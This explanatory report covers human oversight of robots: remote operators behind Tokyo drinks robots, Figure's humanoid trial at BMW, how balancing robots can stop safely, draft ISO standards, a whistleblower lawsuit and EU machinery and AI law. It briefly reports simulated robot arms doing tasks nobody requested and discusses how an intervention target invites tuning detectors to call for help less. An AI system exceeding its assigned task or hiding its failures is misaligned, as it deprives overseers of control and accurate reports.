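The published figures do not yet show the decline in human intervention. In 2022 NVIDIA, whose chips the robots use, reported that the robots restocked drinks automatically more than 98 percent of the time. Tomioka's figure two years later was 96 percent, and Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, summarising the 2025 report, says people had to intervene about 4 percent of the time. The robots may have moved into more difficult stores, or the companies may have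 counted differently, so the lower figures are not evidence that the robots got worse. Telexistence's 2026 announcement contains no newer rate.

Critics see the same arrangement as a way of hiding labour. Telexistence openly mentions its operators in its announcements, but how much work they do remains hard to see. At 40 hours a week each, 60 operators supply a little over an hour of paid time per store per day. According to The Robot Report, each robot replaces one to three hours of work a day. By this rough estimate, between a third and all of that labour has moved to Manila instead of disappearing. The operators spend some of their paid time waiting for calls, so they could probably serve more stores.

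Telexistence says FamilyMart stores that tried the system early cut the work involved by about 70 percent, but that figure measures work per store and leaves out the operators in another country. Part of the saving comes from wages. Slashdot reports that the operators earn $250 to $315 a month. *Robot Operator*, a job advertisement from Astro Robotics, lists a college degree and shifts that include weekends as requirements. Tomioka says the jobs pay better than traditional retail work in the Philippines. These claims about pay may both be true, but they don't show that the robot is more capable than its failure rate suggests. The operators also help train the system, which is meant to reduce the number of operators needed.

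Both sides could be right about different periods, and the next few years offer a fairly clear test. Telexistence plans to start installing its robots in FamilyMart stores across Japan in January 2027. At 2025 staffing levels, 3,000 stores would need 600 operators. If the company can run them with 100, remote operation will have been a transitional stage, but if it needs 600, the robots will have created a large, permanent workforce that customers never see.

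## Humanoid robots: Figure at BMW and the problem of stopping safely

A drinks robot in Tokyo can stand still until someone in Manila responds. A two-legged robot can't wait as easily, because its motors have to keep running to hold it upright, and it falls over if someone cuts the power.

Humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, are starting to work in factories. Their makers expect them to fit into buildings designed for people. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of the humanoid maker Agility, says in Machine Design's *Physical AI Hype vs Reality* that the company's robot Digit can move materials between workstations without customers having to redesign their facilities. One of the best-known trials, at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, used robots from Figure AI, a Californian company that Brett Adcock founded in 2022.

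### Loading sheet metal at Spartanburg

Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment of the company's second-generation robot, Figure 02. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed three of them on a welding fixture, a frame that holds parts in position. Conventional robot arms then welded the parts and fed them into the main line. The hard part was placing the metal to within 5 millimetres in 2 seconds.

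Figure reports that its robot ran for more than 1,250 hours and handled more than 90,000 parts, which went into more than 30,000 BMW X3 cars. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or 25 five-day weeks. The robot therefore ran full shifts for only about half of the 11 months, which matches the six months of daily running that Figure mentions.

Figure's early work at BMW was more modest than its publicity suggested. In February 2025 Adcock wrote that a "fleet" of robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. According to a BMW spokesperson cited in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI ...* (Del Rey, 2025), one robot at a time practised picking up and placing parts outside production hours until some time in March. The robots then began doing the same job during production, one at a time. *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly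 Plant* (Assembly Magazine, 2025) reports that the whole trial used two robots.

### Three targets without results

Figure set three measures for the robot.

| Measure | What it counts | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | One complete cycle, including loading after the fixture's door opens | 84 seconds, with 37 for loading |
| Placement accuracy | Cycles in which all three parts are loaded correctly | Over 99% per shift |
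| Interventions | Times a person must pause or reset the robot | Zero per shift |

Figure does not report whether the robot met any of these targets, as Assembly Magazine also noted. BMW has not reported this either. In early 2026, BMW Group repeated the totals for hours, parts and cars and said the trial had confirmed that humanoids can do precise, repetitive work safely, but it did not say how many interventions there were. Figure presumably has the number, since its report refers to "every intervention logged".

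According to the published totals, the robot loaded 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours. At three parts per cycle, that is 30,000 cycles, or roughly one every 150 seconds on average, compared with the target of 84 seconds. At 84 seconds per cycle without a break, it would have loaded about 160,000 parts. The robot may have spent much of the time waiting for the line, so the totals don't show whether it met the target.

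The accuracy and intervention targets are also hard to meet together. A ten-hour shift has room for about 428 cycles of 84 seconds, so an accuracy just over 99 percent allows four bad ones. If a person has to pause the robot to correct each of them, the shift still misses the intervention target. The robot can meet both targets only if it corrects its own mistakes or if somebody straightens the parts without pausing or resetting it. In the second case, people are still doing work that isn't counted as an intervention. Velagapudi told Machine Design that in logistics and manufacturing even a 99 percent success rate can be a failure if the other 1 percent constantly needs people.

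### What a target of zero rewards

Interventions are worth counting for good reasons. A success rate doesn't account for the person standing by to rescue the robot, and when a robot that supplies a welding line stops, it can hold up every machine behind it. Zero is also a clear goal for engineers, whereas a target of five a shift might lead everyone to accept five as normal.

Figure counts pauses and resets together, even though a reset usually follows a failure and a pause may prevent one. If a technician pauses the robot because it is stepping towards a colleague, the shift misses its target even though the technician did the right thing. If anybody's bonus or reputation depends on the count, the easiest way to improve it is to wait a little longer and hope that no pause is needed. The word "must" in the definition makes this worse, because someone can always argue afterwards that a pause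 was unnecessary.

Workers at Ford's Dearborn plant rarely pulled the cord, and a count near zero at Spartanburg would be just as hard to interpret without a separate record of what went wrong. No public evidence shows that anyone at BMW hesitated to pause the robot. Neither company has explained whether the target applied only to the robot's designers or also to the staff on the floor, where it could do the most harm.

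Engineers can pursue the same target through software. If they make a failure detector less sensitive, the robot will call for help less often and interventions will fall. The accuracy measure would capture some of the resulting mistakes, such as badly placed parts, but not an arm passing close to somebody's head.

A goal of zero makes more sense for resets alone. Factories should record who paused the robot and why, but set no target for pauses. A needless pause of 84 seconds loses one cycle in 428, less than a quarter of one percent of the shift's output, and managers could tell workers this. The record should also include help that Figure's definition omits, such as correcting a part by hand or steering the robot remotely.

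### What BMW has deployed since

BMW has continued its humanoid trials. BMW Group (2026) announced on 25 June that Figure 03, the successor model, would start work in logistics at Spartanburg. The robot takes unsorted parts from large containers and places them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes this as a first demonstration and says the robot also pulls a heavy cart on wheels. It gives no success rate or intervention count.

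A BMW spokesperson said the aim for now was to validate the application and gather experience, and gave no target for the number of robots, according to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*. Figure has published a success rate for its robots in homes, but not a similar one for Spartanburg. In September 2026 it reported that its robots had completed 237 of 420 household tasks, or 56 percent, in homes where they had not trained, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

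Human judgment is harder to arrange for sorting parts than it was for loading a fixture. A part in the wrong slot does not stop the robot, so the mistake may go unnoticed until an assembly worker reaches for the part. By then the trolley has left, and someone other than the person watching the robot finds the mistake. A count of interventions would also miss these mistakes.

BMW first tested AEON, a wheeled humanoid from Hexagon, at its Leipzig plant in Germany in December 2025. It planned a second test from April 2026 and a full pilot from that summer, in battery assembly and component manufacturing. A wheeled robot can still fall when it loses power if it balances on two wheels, while a broad, heavy base keeps it upright.

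### Why a walking robot cannot just stop

When a fixed robot arm loses power, brakes hold its joints and the floor supports its base. If brakes locked a humanoid's legs, it would stay upright only if its weight happened to be above its two small feet and nobody bumped into it. In the middle of a step, its weight often isn't above its feet.

Even with full power, a walking robot can't stop on the spot. Its body keeps moving forward, and it has to put a foot far enough ahead to catch itself. Robot engineers call the place where the foot has to land the capture point. In a simple model, its distance ahead of the robot's centre of mass is

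d = v × √(h ÷ g)

- v is the speed at which the centre of mass is moving.
- h is the height of the centre of mass above the floor.
- g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared.

Digit's top walking speed is 1.2 metres per second. To stop from that speed, a robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up has to place a foot 1.2 × √(0.9 ÷ 9.81), or about 0.36 metres, ahead. If a command freezes its legs before the foot gets there, the robot topples forward with its motors still running. A safe stop therefore needs time and free floor for at least one more step. If a pallet is in the way, the robot may be unable to stop safely, even if it could have done so a second earlier.

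A fall is serious. Figure 02 weighs 70 kilograms and is about 170 centimetres tall, according to BMW Group (2024). If it tipped over at its feet like a rigid pole, its head would reach the floor at √(3 × g × height), or about 7 metres per second. That is 28 times the industrial robot standard's normal limit for an arm in manual mode. Starting from a lean of five degrees, the fall would take about 1.2 seconds, which leaves a person who is looking elsewhere little chance to move. A real robot without power would probably buckle at the knees and land closer and more slowly, so the pole is a pessimistic model. But a designer can't count on the knees giving way, since a jammed joint may be the reason for the stop.

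### Crouching, standing or keeping people away

To stop safely, a humanoid robot could lower itself to the floor before its power goes off. This would be a category 1 stop. On a legged robot, the movement has to end in a posture that holds without motors, such as a deep crouch with both hands on the ground. Digit's emergency button also starts a category 1 stop, according to Machine Design. Digit's safety controller meets performance level d.

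A controlled crouch needs working tilt and joint-position sensors, enough battery for a last strong effort by the legs, and a second or two. It also needs balancing software that works when something else has gone wrong. The button and its controller can be extremely reliable while the software that performs the crouch is much less so, and a person beside the robot depends on all three. Many faults would still let the robot crouch, but a dead hip motor might not. At BMW, for instance, the part of Figure 02 that failed most often was the forearm, which the robot does not need for standing.

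Crouching is also wrong in some emergencies. If the 70-kilogram robot has pinned someone against a rack, it may drag the person down as it crouches. In that case, the arms should stop immediately while the legs hold the body in place. The designer has to settle this in advance, because a frightened person pressing the button will not choose between two kinds of stop.

A second answer is to leave the power on and let the robot stand, similar to the monitored standstill of a fixed arm. But a standing humanoid constantly makes small movements to keep its balance, and a shove may force it to take a step. The monitor would have to distinguish these movements from dangerous ones, and it couldn't cut the power as a last resort, as it can with an arm, because the robot would fall.

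Standing also drains the battery. Figure 03 works for four to five hours on a charge, according to Automotive Logistics. With a tenth of a 4.5-hour charge left, it can run for 27 minutes at its working rate, perhaps longer if it only stands. In the earlier example of one remote operator with 50 robots, one call in 100 waited longer than that. A standing robot should therefore have a timer that makes it sit down while it still has enough charge to do so. The timer would also limit the risk of overheating, which affected the help-desk robot whose minder had gone to a meeting.

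The remaining option is to keep people out of the robot's reach and accept that it may fall. Only this measure still works when the battery, sensors and software all fail at once. But it takes up floor space and removes part of the reason for buying a humanoid, which was to work in places laid out for people.

### How far a falling robot can reach

A rough estimate of the danger zone starts with the robot's height, because a rigid robot that tips over lands with its head about that far from its feet. Anything it holds above its head reaches farther, and it may stumble forward before it falls. The distances added for the held object and the stumble are assumptions.

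| Contribution | Distance |
|---|---|
| Height of Figure 02 | 1.7 m |
| Raised arms or a part held overhead | 0.5 m |
| Stumbling for half a second at 1.2 metres per second | 0.6 m |
| Total | 2.8 m |

Nobody knows in advance which way the robot will fall, so the zone is a circle. It covers about 9 square metres if its radius is the robot's height, and about 25 if the radius is 2.8 metres. The circle also moves with the robot, and Figure 02 took roughly 40 steps for every three parts it loaded. If it walks between a rack and a fixture 3 metres apart, the area it could fall on is about 41 square metres, using the larger radius.

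A fence around that strip has to hold when a 70-kilogram robot falls against it. A factory could instead use scanners and have the robot crouch whenever someone approaches, but the scanners would have to detect the person early. If detection takes 0.1 seconds and crouching takes 2 seconds, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.4 metres in that time, so the robot has to start crouching when the person is still 6.2 metres away. A one-second crouch would reduce this to about 4.6 metres. Few aisles in a car plant are wide enough for either distance, and every passer-by would interrupt the work.

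The estimate is too cautious if the robot folds at the knees, but not cautious enough if it lets go of a loaded cart as it falls. BMW told Automotive Logistics that it consults safety experts early about clearances and spacing for Figure 03, but has not published any distances. For Figure 02, the spokesperson told Del Rey that the fixture was inside a contained work cell, where other robots welded the parts. That doesn't show how close people could come to the humanoid as it walked between the shelf and the cell.

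### The draft standard ISO 25785-1

No published ISO safety standard covers balancing robots in factories. The proposal for one, in BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, describes the gaps in existing standards. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks but excludes machines that have to balance. ISO 13482 covers some mobile robots outside industry but not those in factories.

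ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", ISO's term for robots that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. The number of legs, wheels or arms doesn't matter, so the standard covers four-legged inspection robots as well as humanoids. It applies only in workplaces that the public can't freely enter, which excludes robots in shops and homes. It also excludes robots that handle molten metal or acid.

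Like ISO 10218, the standard will cover the robot in Part 1 and its integration into an application in a later Part 2. Part 2 will address much of what matters in a fall, such as the load and the people nearby. A company that buys a humanoid soon after Part 1 appears may therefore have no standard yet for integrating it into the workplace.

The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. Because of the word "solely", a robot that normally walks by itself and occasionally accepts help from a remote operator seems to stay within the scope. So does one that walks by itself while a person steers its arms, because the exclusion concerns only travel. But a humanoid that a person always steers with a joystick is outside the scope. That may be reasonable for collisions, since the operator is choosing the path. It is harder to defend for falls,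 because the robot's software has to keep it upright whoever is steering.

In June 2026 ISO listed Part 1 as a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means the committee had begun consulting on the text. The public summary says it will cover all significant hazards but does not specify how a robot should stop. The draft still has to go through a wider round of comments and votes before publication. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication in the middle of 2028.

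Novanta adds that the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers find the technical means. This approach suits a young technology, since a rule that every humanoid must crouch would be wrong for a robot that has someone pinned. It also leaves more to judgment, because a manufacturer and an inspector could disagree about whether a particular way of falling is safe enough. They would need an agreed test to settle the question.

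### Measuring balance

A study group at the IEEE, an international association of engineers, worked on this problem. Oitzman (2025), in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*, reports that more than 60 people took part, led by Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International. The group proposed how several standards bodies could divide the work on classification, stability, and interaction between people and robots, but did not write a standard itself.

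The group asked for quantitative measures of a robot's stability, tests of those measures, and safety standards specific to balancing robots. It also wanted this work to cover how a robot behaves when it falls and how to predict the risk.

The capture point suggests how such a measure might work. If a push sets a standing robot's centre of mass moving at 0.3 metres per second, the capture point moves about 9 centimetres ahead of it. A robot whose feet extend 12 centimetres in front of its centre of mass can absorb that push without stepping. At 0.5 metres per second, the capture point is 15 centimetres ahead, so the robot has to step. A laboratory could push the robot harder and harder and record when it first steps and when it first falls. The results would help an integrator decide whether people may squeeze past the robot while it stands waiting.

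Predicting a fall would be more useful still, because the robot would have time to fold its legs or drop a load away from people. Software can predict a fall when the capture point moves beyond any place the robot can reach with its foot. But like the failure detectors for robot arms, the software can raise a false alarm, which puts a working robot on the floor, or miss a fall until it is too late to respond.

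In September 2025 Prather expected the standards to take another 18 to 36 months. Oitzman concluded that companies could not safely deploy humanoids alongside people until the standards were finished, and that nobody would deploy them in volume before 2027. Some makers have sought certification without waiting for those standards. According to Machine Design, an OSHA-recognised testing laboratory has approved Digit, which also meets several general machinery standards, including ISO 13849. The machinery standards can establish that a stop function is reliable, but they were not written for a machine that falls when it stops.

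### The lawsuit over safety at Figure

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in a federal court in California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Gruendel claims Figure fired him for warning executives about its robots. His statements about the robots are allegations, and Figure denies his claims.

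Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint at length. Gruendel alleges that when he arrived, Figure had no formal safety procedures, incident reporting or risk assessment for its robots. He says that in July 2025 he tested how hard a robot could hit and measured a force twenty times the threshold of pain, which he calculated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. He also describes a malfunctioning robot that narrowly missed an employee when it punched a refrigerator, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door.

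Gruendel's complaint, as Gizmodo reports it, alleges that Gruendel pressed for an emergency stop button to protect employees who had to be near the robots, and that Figure first cooperated and then more or less abandoned the effort. The law firm DDG summarises the complaint a little differently, saying that Gruendel recommended keeping a certified emergency-stop system and objected when Figure discontinued certification work. The difference matters on the floor because nobody can stop the robot by hand if there is no button, while an uncertified button may work every day without any independent body having confirmed that it will work when someone needs it.

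Kalil, in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, reports that the complaint also claims employees stood close to the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable stop controls. If this claim and the measured forces are both accurate, the staff had little protection of any kind. Unless something reliably limits its speed near people, a robot that can hit this hard cannot rely on gentle contact for safety the way a light arm under power and force limiting does.

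Gruendel also alleges that Figure showed investors a safety plan and then "gutted" it the same month the funding round closed, according to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025), a repost of CNBC's report. The round valued the company at $39 billion.

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court, Gizmodo reports. According to the complaint, Figure attributed the dismissal to a change in business direction, and Gruendel had received a raise of $10,000 a year the day after the July impact test. If documents confirm the raise, it would weaken the claim of poor performance, but it would not show that the robots were dangerous.

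Gruendel wants damages and a jury trial. In December 2026 Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that none of the claims had been tested at trial. Even a verdict might not settle how well Figure's robots stop, because the case is about why the company dismissed him.

The incidents in the press accounts concern Figure's own staff, not BMW's, so they don't contradict Figure's statement that it logged interventions at Spartanburg. Figure could have counted every reset on BMW's line and still had no system for near misses in its own building. The need for such a system has probably grown since Gruendel left. In November 2026, Adcock said Figure had well over a thousand robots on a campus with 700 to 800 staff.

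## European law on autonomous machines and human oversight

Figure decides for itself how to record interventions and near misses. Manufacturers selling autonomous machines in the European Union will have less freedom from 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive. The regulation restricts where these machines may go and what a remote supervisor may tell them to do, and it specifies what they must record.

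A second law, the AI Act, devotes an article to human oversight. The Act was due to apply directly to some robots, but after an amendment in July 2026 it no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Commission now has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

### Duties on machines that learn

The *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) lists the health and safety requirements a machine must meet before anyone sells it in the EU or puts it into service. A company that builds robots for its own warehouses counts as their manufacturer, so it has the same duties as one that sells them.

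Three requirements apply specifically to control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying levels of autonomy.

The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. Engineers can enforce the movement space fairly easily, for example with a conventional controller that rejects any command to move the arm past a boundary. The task is harder to enforce. When Jang and colleagues gave simulated arms no instruction, the arms completed tasks nobody had requested, and a boundary around the kitchen would not have prevented this.

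If software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and somebody must keep the data for a year. The data is kept only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the requirements. The rule gives injured workers and safety representatives no right to see the data, and it does not cover a model that only chooses how to pick things up. All machines need a second log, which covers new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. That log also covers "an intervention", but the word seems to mean interference with the machine's software, not a worker pausing the robot.

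People must also be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The text does not define a correction, but restoring an earlier version of a model after a bad update or lowering a speed limit would presumably qualify. If the manufacturer can make corrections only over the internet, the machine would not meet this requirement while disconnected.

A robot may keep learning while in use, but neither the robot nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. A packing robot could therefore learn a better grasp from human corrections, but not a higher speed near people.

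Some more general requirements also affect human judgment. Manufacturers must reduce stress and fatigue as far as possible, and the principles they must consider include avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and avoiding a work rate set by the machine. Bainbridge argued against such monitoring in 1983. The principle on work rate is relevant to jobs like Vulcan's inductor, who has to keep three robots supplied. Maintenance points should be outside danger zones, but the sensor Regina Elsea was trying to clear was inside one.

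### The supervisor of a mobile robot

The regulation has separate rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which travels and works in an area without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information and alerts and give a few orders. The regulation calls this surveillance "non permanent", so the supervisor is on call but need not watch constantly.

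The supervisor may do only three things through this function:

- stop the machine
- start it
- move it to a safe position and a safe state.

The machine must accept even these orders only when the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and its protective devices are working. The information the supervisor receives must give a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and where it is. It must also alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need a response, whether present or imminent. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active.

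The robot's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while the robot follows a supervisor's remote order. The robot must also work in an enclosed, protected zone or carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment requires it.

These rules are much stricter about restarting than anything Telexistence has published about its drinks robots. An operator whose headset shows only a shelf and a gripper would not have the required view, and an operator who steers an arm with joysticks is doing more than the supervisory function allows. A mobile robot that needs such help in Europe would need a separate remote-control mode with its own rules, such as a requirement that the machine stop automatically if it receives no validation signal within a set time.

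The regulation sets no maximum number of machines per supervisor and no time limit for answering an alert. One person could legally be responsible for 50 robots, as long as each can wait safely. The words "where relevant" also make it unclear which machines need a supervisor. *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by CEMA, which represents Europe's farm-machinery makers, calls the supervisor a "possibility".

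### When an outside body must check a learned component

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. For a few categories they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national government. Learned safety functions are among these categories, whether the manufacturer buys them as a separate component or builds them into the machine.

The assessment of a system built into a robot covers only that system. If a supplier sells a learned component separately and has already had it assessed, a robot maker can install it without having the machine certified again for that reason alone.

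The difference from conventional technology is clearest for devices that detect people. The maker of an ordinary laser scanner can do its own assessment if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, but a learned detector that does the same job always needs assessment by a notified body.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Most robot makers train a model, freeze it and install it, so it no longer learns in use. Cristal Standards (2025), in a company blog, argues that frozen models still count because the evolution took place during training. The opposite reading, that frozen models do not count, relies on a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the law's preamble) that excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving" that only executes programmed functions. The rules on risk assessment also refer to behaviour that evolves over the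 machine's life.

The broader reading, which covers frozen models, seems better. Another recital bases the separate treatment on dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a frozen model is opaque and depends on its training data. It also wasn't programmed in the ordinary sense. But a recital cannot settle the question, and until a court or the Commission does, a cautious manufacturer will go to a notified body.

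### AI inside the safety function or under its control

A conventional safety circuit usually fails because a part breaks. Engineers know roughly how often relays and chips fail, so they can add a second channel and a self-test and calculate how often the whole circuit will fail dangerously. A learned detector can miss a person even when every part is working, and it may do so again whenever the same conditions return, for instance when someone in a dark coat crouches in front of a dark shelf.

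A second detection channel may not help if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two detectors each miss one person in 1,000 and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same person one time in a million. But two copies of the same model, given the same image, will make the same mistake, so the pair still misses one person in 1,000.

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), *Functional safety and AI systems*, separates the ways in which AI can affect a machine's safety. Its levels look roughly like this in a warehouse:

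| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside a safety function | A camera model that stops the robot when it detects a person |
| B | Helps engineers develop a safety function | A tool that generates tests for the stop controller |
| C | Has no safety function but can affect one indirectly | A picking model that often swings the arm towards people |
| D | Has no safety function and is too well separated to affect one | A model that forecasts stock |

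The report also sorts AI technologies into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods to reduce the risk sufficiently, and engineers can identify them. No such methods are known for Class III. A small model whose behaviour engineers can check completely might belong in Class I, but a vision-language-action model would be hard to place there.

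A picking model at level C can be unreliable without endangering anyone, provided a conventional safety function limits what it can do. The designer has to assume the worst command the model could output. If the arm normally moves at 0.5 metres per second but can reach 1.5, the protective distance has to allow for 1.5, or a conventional limiter has to cap the speed at 0.5.

Keeping AI out of the safety function is the safer design for most robots, but it reduces output somewhat. A simple scanner reacts to a pallet just as it does to a person, so the robot stops more often than it needs to. A learned detector could tell the two apart, which gives companies a reason to put AI inside the safety function. Some companies may have to, because a humanoid can't stop safely without its balancing software, and if that software is a learned model, it is part of the safety function.

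The technical report only gives information. Its successor, the three-part specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements, guidance and worked examples. Notified bodies will need something like it, because the Machinery Regulation requires them to assess learned safety functions but contains no test for doing so.

### Why test hours are not enough

A manufacturer might hope to prove a learned safety function by running it for a long time without an accident. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

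e^(−λT)

The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95 percent of such runs. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives

λ = ln(20) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

The bound depends only on the hours:

| Hours without a dangerous failure | Upper bound per hour | One robot running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 0.0024 | 52 days |
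| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 3.4 years |
| 3,000,000 | 0.000001 | 342 years |

Protective stops on industrial robots are normally allowed no more than one dangerous failure per million hours, and confirming that by testing would take about three million hours without one. Even if Figure's robot had no dangerous failures in its 1,250 hours at BMW, that would rule out only rates above one in 417 hours, which is 2,400 times the limit. The robot may be much safer than that, but confirming it would take a longer run.

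A thousand robots could complete three million hours in 125 days. If one dangerous failure occurred, the bound would rise to about 4.7 ÷ T, and they would need 4.7 million hours in total. A new version of the model may also behave differently, so hours from the old version are only weak evidence about the new one. A company that retrained its detector every month would need almost 4,200 robots running nonstop to test each version before the next one arrived.

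Only approaches by people test a person detector, so hours in an empty aisle don't count. If people approach a robot ten times an hour, three million hours contain 30 million approaches. A manufacturer could collect approaches faster from recorded video, but 30 frames of the same person walking past are not 30 independent tests.

Makers of conventional safety devices calculate a failure rate from data on each component, but there is no equally accepted calculation for a neural network. Testing a learned detector still matters, and the manufacturer also needs evidence about its training data, the conditions in which it works, and the backup that takes over when it is wrong. For now, it is usually easier to use a conventional device for the critical stop.

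### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI in certain products, where it serves as a safety component and the product needs outside assessment, and AI for certain listed uses, such as hiring. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

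- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last item requires more than a stop button. Cutting power to a humanoid would not satisfy it if the robot then fell on somebody.

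The warning about over-reliance is the weakest part. People who are aware of the problem may still be as badly prepared for a failure as the participants in the experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined, and an overseer who has three seconds per decision cannot use a warning. The Machinery Regulation's principle of avoiding long periods of concentration addresses a cause of the problem, so the two laws work better together.

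Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly concerns the system's design. Article 26 requires the company that uses the system (the deployer) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26 is the provision that would help a worker who wants to halt production without asking a manager.

### What the digital omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and an aviation law. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and came into force three days later.

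As of December 2026, the dates are:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on self-evolving behaviour and supervisors |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for listed uses, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in products still directly under the Act, originally due on 2 August 2027 |
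| By 2 August 2028 | New requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, under the Machinery Regulation |

The omnibus moved machinery from one list in the AI Act to another. The Act's test for high-risk AI and some provisions on testing and on amending other laws still apply to products on the new list, but Article 14, on human oversight, does not. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on human oversight, risk management, data, logs and accuracy. It must also carry over the rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

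The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26, which is understandable because the Machinery Regulation covers those who make and sell machines, not those who use them. But this means a manufacturer may have to build a robot that a person can oversee, while no equivalent rule requires the employer to give that person enough authority to oversee it. General workplace-safety law would have to fill the gap. By contrast, if a warehouse used AI to rate its pickers' performance, both articles would apply directly from December 2027.

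The omnibus also rewrote the definition of a safety component. AI qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as convenience or efficiency, does not qualify. Without the failure test, a manufacturer could call an emergency-braking system "driver assistance" and avoid the stricter rules.

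### One warehouse robot, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer sells a wheeled robot with an arm to a warehouse in the Netherlands in March 2027. The robot takes cartons of up to 15 kilograms from shelves in twelve aisles. A learned model controls the arm, and a conventional laser scanner stops the whole robot when anything comes too close. The scanner also stops the robot for stray pallets, so the manufacturer is considering a learned camera model that recognises people.

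1. The manufacturer identifies the safety functions. The scanner performs one and the picking model does not. The camera model would perform one if the robot relied on it to stop for people.

2. It decides who must assess the robot. With the scanner, the learned picking model doesn't require a notified body. With the camera model, on the broader reading of "self-evolving", a notified body has to assess that model, though not the picking model.

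3. It defines the task and movement space as cartons of up to 15 kilograms in the twelve aisles. A conventional controller enforces the boundaries and the weight limit, whatever the picking model proposes.

4. It provides a supervisory function. The supervisor sees the aisle through cameras and can stop the robot, start it or send it to a parking bay. If the supervisory link fails, the robot stops.

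5. One night a torn carton jams against a shelf post. The robot stops and sends an alert. The supervisor can't use the supervisory function to wriggle the carton free, so a worker has to go to the aisle. The arm must not drop the carton in the meantime, because the regulation also covers loads that fall. Once the worker has left, the supervisor checks the whole area and restarts the robot.

6. If the robot uses the camera model, it records the data behind that model's decisions to stop or carry on, and somebody keeps the data for a year. No rule requires a similar record of why the picking model chose the torn carton. The company should keep one anyway, since it would help engineers prevent the next jam.

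7. Later the warehouse retrains the picking model for a new kind of packaging. If the manufacturer planned for such updates in its risk assessment, little changes. If the update is unplanned, creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and calls for significant new protective measures, the warehouse has made a substantial modification and must carry out a new assessment itself.

European law does not require a robot to ask anyone before lifting a torn carton. If a jar could fall and hit someone, the manufacturer has to deal with the danger, for example by keeping people farther away. Whether the robot asks for help when the only risk is a broken jar is a commercial decision. ISO 10218 makes the same distinction.

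### The dispute over overlapping rules

Manufacturers objected mainly that, under the original arrangement, one robot would have to satisfy two laws, with overlapping risk assessments, documents and inspections. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says the change was made to avoid overlaps. The burden would have fallen largely on small and medium-sized firms, which make up about 98 percent of companies in the machinery sector. The standards meant to show companies how to comply with the AI Act were also late.

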